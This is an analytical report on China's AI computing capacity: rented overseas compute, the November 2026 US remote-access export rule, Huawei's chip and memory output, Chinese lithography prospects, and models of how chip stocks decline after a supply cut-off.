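The amount of compute China rents is very uncertain. ChinaTalk puts it at about 1 million H100-equivalents, within a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That would be more than a third of China's supply and its largest single source of compute, but ChinaTalk's later estimate, for November 2026, was only about a fifth. The biggest item is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, in southern Malaysia. ChinaTalk asked the four large American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts American providers'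 capacity at about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, so even 5% of it would be 800,000.

In Malaysia, for example, outsiders struggle to count rented computing because regulations do not require data centers to reveal their users. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that half could run 500,000 H100s, though some of it surely powers ordinary servers. Nvidia requires its cloud partners there to keep Chinese customers below half of their business.

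Renting spreads the use of compute but leaves control with the owner. The owner can close an account in minutes, and a government with jurisdiction over the owner or the data center can order it to. A rival that depends on rented chips can therefore use the best hardware available, but could lose all of it at once. Smuggled chips are beyond the reach of whoever controls the chip factories, but they age. The clusters that Chinese companies have built for themselves in Southeast Asia fall between these cases. Their owners have no wish to shut anyone out, so closing them would take a decision by the host government.

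The controller can cut off a rival's access to rented chips, but it can't take back the AI models the rival has already built with them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and bring the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) describes. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can do much large-scale training on rented chips, citing connection delays, but carrying the data by hand avoids most of that problem.

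### The American rule of November 2026

For years the United States mostly did not restrict the renting of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, had advised that providing computing power was a service and that its rules covered only goods, software and technology. BIS (2026) announced a rule on 15 November to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip controls. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

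Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is about 750 H100s' worth of computing power, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies to each data center, or to several that share their work. The rule also covers chips that left the United States long ago. If a data center starts using its chips for such customers, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission, as K&L Gates' *BIS Targets Remote Access To Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

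The same rule is meant to close the smuggling routes. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the recipient is an American company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved buyers.

The rule could fall short in several ways. A Chinese company could get 70,000 H100s by renting 700 from each of a hundred unconnected data centers. Data centers that only recommend products or videos are exempt. The licence requirement covers hardware sent to foreign countries or moved within them, so it does not seem to apply to data centers in the United States, where most of the world's AI chips are. BIS may also lack the legal power to control renting. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had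 supported a bill that would have given it this power, apparently because it thought a new law was necessary, and that the bill has not passed. Still, Asian data centers began looking for American customers within weeks, and no restriction on selling chips has reduced a rival's computing power that quickly.

### China's compute by source

ChinaTalk's estimates, from the spring of 2026, are the most complete public breakdown. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

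| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | After a complete cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Wear out slowly |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Wear out slowly, and some still arrive |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Wear out slowly, and production continues |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | End when the owner or its government closes the account |
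| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A second ChinaTalk article reached almost the same total by estimating what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. ChinaTalk claims only that the number is right to within an order of magnitude. The count includes every chip sold, even those that have failed.

Much of the "Chinese" compute in the table came from foreign factories. Huawei's Ascends make up about 700,000 of the 904,000, and many of them contain dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung. China's compute at the end of 2025 therefore reflects what its companies had managed to buy abroad more than what they could make alone.

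China has about 2 million H100-equivalents on its own soil if Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling is right. Epoch AI's median estimate for the compute smuggled in during 2025 alone is 480,000, or 24% of that total. A cut-off that leaked as badly as the 2025 controls would let in about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year. One that stopped 60% of the flow would let in about 200,000, and one that stopped 90% would let in about 50,000. These percentages are guesses, but 60% seems the most likely result of closing the Southeast Asian route while chips remain on sale elsewhere. In the first two cases, smuggling alone would more than replace the 80,000 that China might lose to wear, but in the third it would not. If the number of smuggled servers stayed the same, all three figures would rise over time, because each year's servers are faster than the last.

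## Whether rivals can make their own replacements

If a cut-off stopped 90% of the smuggling into China, the chips that still arrived would fall about 30,000 H100-equivalents a year short of replacing the ones that wear out. Chinese factories would only have to make up that difference to keep the country's stock from shrinking. They already make many times that amount, but with foreign memory and mostly foreign machines. An absolute reversal therefore depends on how much China could make with its own parts, and on how long its factories could run without support from the companies that equipped them.

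### Seven-nanometer chips without EUV

How fine a pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. Engineers can lower k by shaping the light and the mask, but not below 0.25. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. They use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and have an aperture of 1.35, so their smallest possible half-pitch is about 36 nanometers. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and with the usual aperture of 0.33 the limit is about 10 nanometers.

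"7-nanometer" is only a label for a generation of chips, and the tightest lines on these chips have a half-pitch of about 20 nanometers. An EUV machine can print such lines in one exposure. SMIC has to make them in several passes, a method called multipatterning. In the simplest version, the factory splits a dense pattern into two sparser ones, prints and etches one, then prints the other in the gaps. Finer patterns take three or four passes.

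Every pass has to line up with the ones before it. ASML's best immersion machines place a pattern to within 2.5 nanometers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A larger error can leave two wires unconnected, or touching when they should be apart. Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* explains that a factory can align patterns better by measuring more often, and can redo a wafer that came out badly, but both take machine time.

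SMIC's low yield (the share of chips that work) adds to the expense. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, thought the company needed state support to bear it. If a layer takes three passes instead of one and half as many chips work, each good chip uses six times as many exposures for that layer. DUV machines are much cheaper than EUV ones, so the cost rises less than sixfold, but each machine contributes to far fewer chips.

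Large chips suffer most, because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random on the wafer:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × chip area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137 mm² phone processors work, which implies that only 12% of 800 mm² chips would at the same defect rate. Huawei seems to have responded to this problem by using smaller dies. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies of about 665 mm² each, while those in the new Ascend 950 measure about 400 mm². At the defect rate in the example, this change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. Chip companies can also sell dies with the faulty parts switched off, so real yields are probably higher than these figures.

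Analysts disagree about whether SMIC's newest process, N+3, is good enough for AI chips. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found that SMIC uses N+3 and DUV machines to produce a phone processor for Huawei. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that yields will be too low for the much larger chips in data centers, but Epoch AI assumes that SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3. Both may be right if the Ascend 950's smaller dies bring yields high enough. If they don't, Huawei will produce fewer chips than Epoch AI expects.

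### How many chips Huawei can make

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch's model breaks down the 2026 total by the memory each chip uses.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | A slower type than HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
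| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Together these chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output of computing power is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% within Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the rated speed of an Nvidia chip.

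The same output is large compared with the losses from wear. An Ascend 950 has about half the rated speed of an H100, so the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are worth about 120,000 H100-equivalents, already more than the 80,000 that China might lose in a year. The 950PR would add about 375,000 if its memory is also Chinese. It is less versatile because its memory passes data to the processor at half the speed of the 910C's. Huawei designed it for the stage at which an AI model reads a user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic. It is less suited to writing the answer.

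Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make in later years with Chinese HBM alone. Huawei's output would rise to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia's would approach 100 million. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much.

These forecasts depend mainly on how fast CXMT can expand. The model uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. XMC makes a tenth as much and sells it all to Huawei. Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 but only 65% in 2028, as Chinese competitors such as Cambricon and Alibaba buy more. The 2026 estimate is a quarter of what it would otherwise be, because CXMT reaches each rate only at the end of the year and an HBM wafer takes five months to become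 part of a finished chip. Huawei's output would therefore change considerably if CXMT expanded a few months earlier or later.

The model also assumes that memory is the scarcest part. If SMIC's wafers or the packaging ran short first, Huawei would make fewer chips. And the model is based on the present controls, under which CXMT can still buy many foreign machines. A stricter controller could stop those sales, but that might not slow CXMT for years. CXMT and YMTC, which makes flash memory, have stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV lithography machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). But an HBM factory also needs other machines, and a shortage of one of those could slow CXMT sooner.

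More smuggling would not let Huawei match Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considered a case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied to it. Huawei could then make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or about 11% of Nvidia's output. The smuggling would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

The reason is that memory explains less of the gap each year. The study breaks the gap down as follows:

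gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so it produces almost 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 times, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so Nvidia still produces about 100 times as much. Measured by how fast its chips can move data instead of how fast they calculate, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM is closer to Nvidia's, rising from 1.4% of it in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. This comparison is more useful when AI models are writing answers, because their speed is then often limited by how fast the processor gets data from memory.

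Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is rough and makes optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory makers. If they processed 2 million wafers a month and used 30% for HBM, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Nvidia's output in 2028 would still be several times larger. But Huawei's production in that one year would be six to nine times all the compute China has on its own soil today, so an absolute reversal would be impossible unless the controller had stopped that expansion.

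### Faster chips from the same factories

Huawei's chips lag mainly because SMIC cannot pack transistors as tightly as TSMC. SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, against about 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by only about 20%. Epoch AI expects the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's best chips to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to the rated speed of a chip that Nvidia launched in late 2024.

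Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations. Better transistors will provide little of that gain, so Huawei will have to use larger dies or put more dies in each package. Both options use more of SMIC's scarce wafers. Larger dies also have lower yields, and one bad component can ruin a whole package.

Huawei can also make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack, and a system with 8,192 chips is due at the end of 2026. In a system that large, distant chips share connections, so performance depends on software that keeps most of the traffic between neighboring chips. Huawei's software is still weak. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, but it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers helping, and it went back to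 Nvidia chips.

For the longer term, Huawei is counting on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of circuits on another and joins them through dense copper contacts. This fits more transistors over the same area without making each one smaller. Huawei is using it first in a phone processor, where it reports a 54% gain in density. The first Ascend with stacked logic is due in 2030. By 2031, Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometer chip by stacking 5-nanometer-class layers.

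Stacking large AI chips will be much harder than stacking phone processors. If the factory cannot sort out bad dies before joining them, a stack will work only if both of its dies happen to be good. At a yield of 70%, about half of all stacks will work, but at 12% only one or two in a hundred will. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor, and heat from the inner layer is hard to remove. China can still buy most of the bonding equipment because current export controls do not cover much of it, so a controller could make stacking harder still by extending those controls. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic too, in 2028, on a 1.6-nanometer process.

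### Other forecasts

McGuire reached similar percentages in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He assumed that Huawei would make 400,000 AI chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The computing power Huawei produces would then fall from under 3% of Nvidia's to 1%. When he doubled all three production figures, the share fell from 5% to 2%.

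McGuire's middle estimate of how many chips Huawei could make was probably too low. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches his higher estimate, and its forecast for 2026 is halfway between his middle and higher estimates. His conclusion about Huawei's share still holds because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster than Huawei's.

Optimistic forecasts about the quality of China's chips have not held up well. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman found that Huawei's best chip had about a third of the speed of Nvidia's. They thought that memory bandwidth, the speed at which memory supplies data, might reach parity within a generation if Chinese chips kept improving at the same rate, but warned that the HBM controls were an obstacle. Huawei's new 950DT can move 4 terabytes a second, compared with 22 for Nvidia's Rubin. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,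 had said that China was "very, very close" while he was trying to persuade Washington to let Nvidia sell more chips in China.

### Factories without service

The machines in a chip factory wear out too. TrendForce notes that they need regular calibration, new consumable parts, software updates and repairs, and that the machines' manufacturers provide much of this service. A controller could therefore cause a rival's factories to deteriorate by ending the service, as the MATCH Act would do for ASML's machines in China's main fabs. China would then lose the ability to replace its chips while they were wearing out.

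It is hard to tell how quickly this would happen. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, reports that yields in Chinese fabs would start to degrade within 12 to 18 months of losing ASML's maintenance, but it names no source and does not say how far yields would fall. The claim is plausible for multipatterning, where small alignment errors matter most. But the factories would not necessarily stop after 18 months, and a fab whose yield fell from 40% to 30% would still produce three quarters as many good chips as before.

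Hardwareluxx, a German site, reports that about 343 ASML immersion machines are installed in China. It expects that production would not stop immediately if service ended, because Chinese fabs have trained staff, maintenance procedures and stocks of spare parts, though it is unclear how long they could manage. Tom's Hardware reports that some already use outside engineers and grey-market parts to rebuild older ASML machines. Chinese fabs can probably do routine cleaning and calibration and replace ordinary parts. Lenses, precision stages and ASML's own software would be much harder to repair or replace, and TrendForce doubts that outside firms can fully stand in for the manufacturers.

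Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt* reports that in 2024 ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, said the company could service a limited number of restricted machines but could not use American parts. SMIC has since moved to a finer process. This is only weak evidence about the effects of a full ban, since ASML's engineers could still visit.

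China would probably need only a small part of its fleet to make AI chips. About 140 dies of 400 mm² fit on a wafer. If 35% of them work and each Ascend 950 takes two, a wafer yields about 25 chips, so 1.5 million chips need 60,000 wafers a year. Suppose that each wafer goes through 60 immersion exposures, and that a machine manages 900,000 exposures a year, about a third of what ASML's fastest model could do if it never stopped:

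60,000 × 60 / 900,000 = 4 machines

CXMT might use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2028. At 20 exposures per wafer, that would require about 27 more machines. The numbers of exposures are guesses, but China has more than enough machines even if the total of 31 is several times too low. If its fleet lost 10% of its machines each year, about 200 would remain after five years. At 30% a year, the fleet would take more than six years to shrink to 31. Engineers could also strip broken machines for parts, and the government could take working ones from fabs that make chips for phones and cars.

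This calculation probably overstates how secure China's position is. Many of the machines may not align patterns well enough for 7-nanometer chips, and those that do will lose some accuracy as they age. A fab also needs working machines to etch, deposit and inspect material, and the whole line can stop if any one kind is missing. Still, a ban on service would have to disable most of China's machines, or one essential type, to end its production of AI chips.

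A ban on service might even help China in the long run. A pseudonymous article summarized by Hardwareluxx argues that Chinese firms would take over the maintenance, hire ASML's specialists and collect detailed operating data, which would help them build their own machines. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, are more doubtful about how much anyone can learn by taking machines apart. They argue that owning a machine does not give engineers its maker's experience of past failures or its relations with suppliers. They write about EUV, but their point also applies to maintenance. Chinese repair crews would gain some experience of failures themselves, though probably only after ruining many wafers.

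### China's own lithography machines

In July 2026, Reuters reported that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun to produce immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reports planned output of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, figures first published by The Information. ASML installs about 130 such machines in a typical year. Aishengna's first machines need further testing and are to go to SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong, another Chinese chip manufacturer.

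These machines do not yet work as well as ASML's. If they did, 20 would be more than enough to print all of Huawei's AI processors. Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times comparison in which the design resembles a model that ASML released in 2008, and nobody has disclosed its speed or accuracy. It can print 28-nanometer chips in single exposures. TrendForce (2026) adds that multipatterning could take it to 7 nanometers, but with lower yields and more difficult alignment. A factory also has trouble mixing machines from different makers, because each distorts the pattern in a slightly different way.

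China would still depend on foreign suppliers to build the machines. Many important components come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited production in 2026 to about five machines. A controller that included Japan could cut off those parts. China is further along with other equipment. Chinese firms supplied 35% of the equipment the country's fabs bought in 2025, including more than 40% of the etching and deposition machines but only 18% of the lithography machines. Most of those lithography machines were for older chips or packaging.

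AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates when Chinese machines might be ready for large-scale commercial chip production, based on how long ASML and the rest of the industry took to reach that stage. It counts from several possible starting points in China, including some in the history of SMEE, the country's oldest lithography company.

| Goal | Starting point in China | Years taken elsewhere | Forecast |
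|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm chips with DUV | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 30 | 2032 |
| 7 nm chips with DUV | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 27 | 2038 |
| 7 nm chips with DUV | Immersion prototype, 2025 | 8–11 | 2033–2036 |
| 5 nm chips with EUV | National plans of 2015 or 2021 | 23 | 2038–2044 |
| 5 nm chips with EUV | EUV prototype, 2025 | 12–14 | 2037–2039 |

These forecasts depend almost entirely on the history of one company, ASML. Chinese engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked and can avoid its mistakes, such as trying xenon as the source of EUV light before settling on droplets of tin. China has also hired former ASML employees, and a state fund with about $48 billion to invest has made lithography a priority. But AI Futures Project notes that Chinese fabs have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could buy ASML's. Chinese firms also supply less than 1% of the photoresist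 (the light-sensitive coating on the wafer) used in China with the main kinds of DUV machine.

Others expect DUV machines sooner. Analysts at UBS, a Swiss bank, think China will mass-produce immersion machines within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. The July reports fit these forecasts, but building machines is easier than using them to make 7-nanometer chips at an acceptable yield. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the think tank CSIS, also advises caution about Chinese announcements because rumors of progress have often proved false.

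EUV is much further off. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype machine early that year. TrendForce (2026) relays that the machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and can generate EUV light but has not made a working chip. Its builders used parts from older ASML machines and the second-hand market. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. One Chinese research group has a light source of about 100 watts, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer.

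Even a working chip in 2030 would not mean mass production. ASML shipped test machines between 2006 and 2008 and its first full prototype in 2010, but TSMC did not make 5-nanometer chips with EUV until 2020. The UBS analysts expect no viable Chinese alternative to ASML's EUV machines within a decade. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China, which ASML denied. Gilli and colleagues argue that Chinese engineers would learn a good deal about the components from such a machine but would still be unable to build and run competitive copies.

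### Could AI shorten the catch-up?

These timetables come from a period when people did nearly all of the research. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own progress: improving AI software, designing better chips and chipmaking technology, and helping to build more factories and robots that produce chips. Improving software is the fastest because it needs no new hardware. A rival without replacement chips would care most about the other two, which depend on machines and materials that take time to make and test.

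AI Futures Project suggests that AI could help write the millions of lines of code that EUV machines run on, replace some experiments with better simulations, run more experiments in automated laboratories, and learn more from each one. But engineers must still physically test light sources, coatings and lenses, and find out how they behave over months of use. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and a single late component can hold up the rest.

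Suppose reaching mass production takes twelve years at the normal pace, and half of this is physical building and testing that AI cannot speed up. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.6 years. If physical work accounts for 80% of the time, it takes almost ten years. AI would save more time if it also reduced the number of tests, but each full round of testing would still take months, because that is how long a wafer takes to become a finished chip. Engineers can therefore complete only a few full rounds in sequence each year, although they can try many variations in each round.

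The controller would also benefit from AI, as it would from better training methods, so AI would not necessarily narrow the gap between the two sides. But a rival could prevent an absolute reversal without catching up with ASML, by keeping its old machines running or building ones good enough to replace a few percent of its chips each year. AI might help with these tasks sooner than with matching ASML, by diagnosing faults or writing substitute control software for machines already in the fab. The rival's existing chips could run that AI even if they were too few to train a leading model.

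### Rivals other than China

Few other countries could replace their own AI chips. South Korea is best placed, since it can make both advanced processors and HBM, but its factories would face the same slow decay as China's if foreign toolmakers stopped servicing them. Taiwan would have the same problem and would also have to import most of its HBM. Japan is trying to start making leading-edge chips through a new company, Rapidus. The Netherlands has no factory that makes advanced processors.

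India, the Gulf states and most of Europe would have to build AI chip production almost from nothing. So would the American cloud companies if one of them, or their own government, cut off the others' chip supply. Google and Amazon design AI chips, but neither owns a fab. After a cut-off, such rivals could get more chips only by smuggling them or buying them second-hand.

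## How long starvation would take

The easiest case to calculate is a rival that cannot make chips, smuggle them or buy them second-hand, because its stock can only shrink. The harder cases add chips that fail faster as they age, replacements that still arrive, and a controller whose own stock keeps growing. The calculations below are original to this report and use other people's measurements and estimates as inputs.

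### A stock that nobody replenishes

Let S₀ be the rival's stock on the day of the cut-off and d its attrition rate. If chips fail at a constant rate:

stock after t years = S₀ × e^(−d × t)

The stock halves after about 0.69 / d years (ln 2 / d) and falls to a tenth after about 2.3 / d years (ln 10 / d).

| Attrition rate | Years to half | Years to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 115 |
| 3% | 23 | 77 |
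| 4% | 17 | 58 |
| 9% | 7.7 | 26 |
| 25% | 2.8 | 9.2 |

Yearly losses shrink along with the stock, because a failed chip cannot fail again. Shilov multiplied Meta's 9% by three to get a three-year loss of 27%, but the formula gives 24%.

The evidence on chip failure supports rates of 2 to 9% a year, with 4% as the middle estimate. Goedecke also mentions an anonymous commenter whose university cluster lost fewer than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or under 4% a year. A rate of 25% a year would require a serious problem, such as a defect like Titan's or an inability to repair servers. *ReviveMoE* cites monthly failure rates of 2 to 5% from IBM. At those rates, an owner who could repair nothing would lose 22 to 46% of its machines in a year, though it could move most of the chips from the failed machines to other servers.

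A real stock of chips also contains good and bad batches. On Titan, the older batch of GPUs failed so much more often that *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) analyzes that batch alone, to avoid biased estimates. Suppose half of a rival's chips fail at 20% a year and the other half at 4%. The whole stock loses 12% a year at first, but the losses slow because the weaker chips fail first. It takes 7 years to halve and 40 to reach a tenth of its original size, compared with 5.8 and 19 years if the 12% rate held. A controller that saw heavy losses in the first two years could easily overestimate losses over the next ten.

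### If chips wear out together

Wear-out has the opposite effect, since it makes the failure rate rise with age. We can add it to the constant rate of 4% as a second cause of failure, using the Weibull curve (the formula behind the bathtub curve) with a β of 5 and an η of 12 years:

share still working = e^(−0.04 × t − (t / 12)^5)

A chip fails from whichever cause comes first. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) treats Titan's two main kinds of GPU fault the same way. The values 5 and 12 are guesses, chosen so that wear-out causes few failures before about the eighth year.

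| Age in years | Still working, constant 4% | Still working, with wear-out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 81% |
| 7 | 76% | 71% |
| 10 | 67% | 45% |
| 12 | 62% | 23% |
| 15 | 55% | 3% |

With wear-out, the stock halves in 9.5 years instead of 17 and falls to a tenth of its original size in 13 years instead of 58. The curves with and without wear-out are hard to tell apart using existing data. The Titan records that *SSH-Net* uses cover just under seven years, and at that age the curves are only five percentage points apart. Nobody has tracked a large stock of AI chips long enough to see which curve is right.

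The ages in the table count from a chip's first use, so a rival with old hardware would reach the steep part of the curve sooner, but China's hardware is young. By ChinaTalk's count, the A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese customers bought legally before 2024 amount to about 217,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the 2 million on Chinese soil at the end of 2025. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) says the vast majority of Huawei's Ascends are likely less than two years old. If chips wear out at around ten years old, most of China's would wear out in the mid-2030s.

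### What a leak does

Now let the rival obtain new compute at a steady rate of F a year, from smugglers or from its own factories:

stock after t years = F / d + (S₀ − F / d) × e^(−d × t)

The second part fades with time, and the stock settles at F / d, the yearly inflow multiplied by the average life of a chip (1 / d). If 9% of chips wear out each year, a yearly inflow equal to 9% of the rival's starting stock keeps the stock constant. A larger inflow makes it grow, and an inflow of 4.5% eventually cuts it to half.

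At 4% annual attrition, the stock can fall below half its starting level only if the yearly inflow stays under 2% of that level. For China's 2 million H100-equivalents, that is 40,000 a year, or about 2,000 servers with eight B200s each. To bring the stock below a tenth of its starting level, the controller would have to keep the inflow under 400 such servers a year. Stopping 90% of 2025's smuggling would still let in about 50,000 H100-equivalents a year. China's stock would then never fall below 62% of its starting level, even if the country made no chips.

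These calculations assume a constant inflow, but the same number of smuggled chips adds more computing power each year as chips improve. Suppose a leak adds 1% of the starting stock in the first year and grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, in line with performance per chip. With 9% attrition, the stock falls to 80% of its starting level after about four years and then begins to rise. For China, that leak would start at about 1,000 servers a year, or three a day. To stop the leak's computing power from growing, the controller would have to cut the number of smuggled chips every year.

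### China's output against its losses

China's stock of 2 million H100-equivalents loses 80,000 a year at 4% attrition, 180,000 at 9% and 500,000 at 25%. Huawei's expected output of 880,000 in 2026 exceeds all three. But much of that output contains memory from abroad, so whether the stock would shrink depends on which chips we count. In the table below, the break-even rate is the attrition rate at which failures would equal the inflow of new chips.

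| Inflow counted | H100-equivalents a year | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 44% |
| Only chips with Chinese memory of any kind, 2026 | about 495,000 | 25% |
| Only chips with Chinese HBM, 2026 | about 120,000 | 6% |
| Only chips with Chinese HBM, 2028 | about 1 million | 50% |

The second row assumes that the slower memory in the Ascend 950PR comes from CXMT, which Epoch AI considers possible. On that assumption, Huawei's present output of chips with Chinese memory would replace losses even at 25% attrition. Its output of chips with Chinese HBM currently covers the middle estimate of attrition but not the high one. If that shortfall lasted, the stock would level off at two thirds of its present size under 9% attrition. If Huawei reaches 1 million in 2028, the shortfall will end well before then.

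The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 Ascend chips, a quarter of Epoch AI's best estimate. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, according to You and colleagues. Those 200,000 chips are worth 70,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of models. Unaided production at that level would roughly replace what China loses at 4% attrition, but not at 9%.

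The stock has also grown since the end of 2025. With Huawei's 2026 output added, it is probably close to 3 million, so losses at 9% would be about 270,000 a year. If the 950PR's memory is Chinese, Huawei's output with Chinese memory would still be nearly twice those losses. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic chips will take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year, so a complete stop on foreign sales would remove only a small part of the country's open purchases. A ban on finished chips therefore cannot produce an absolute reversal against China, and the controller would have to stop the factories as well.

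### Why the rival's share falls anyway

The relative case needs one more quantity, the factor g by which the controller's stock grows each year. If the rival receives nothing, the ratio of its stock to the controller's changes like this:

ratio after t years = starting ratio × e^(−d × t) / g^t

years to halve = ln 2 / (d + ln g)

If the controller's stock grows 2.5 times a year, ln g is 0.92. If 9% of the rival's chips fail each year, the ratio of the rival's stock to the controller's halves in 0.69 years, or a little over eight months. If none of the rival's chips failed, it would halve in about nine months.

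A rival's share falls mainly because the controller's stock grows while the rival can't buy more chips. If the controller let the rival keep buying chips and the rival's stock doubled every year, the ratio would halve in about three years. Ending the purchases shortens this to nine months. The failure of the chips the rival already has saves less than a month more, bringing the time to eight months.

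Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the world's compute without deducting retired chips, because Epoch AI expects them to have only a small effect on such a fast-growing total. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips less than two years old make up 84% of it. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about as much compute as China had on its own soil at the start of the year.

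Epoch AI's factor of 2.5 is the yearly growth in additions to the stock, and the stock grows that fast only while the additions do. At that rate, each year's additions make up 60% of the year-end stock. If factories then held their output constant, the stock would grow 1.6-fold in the first year, 1.4-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

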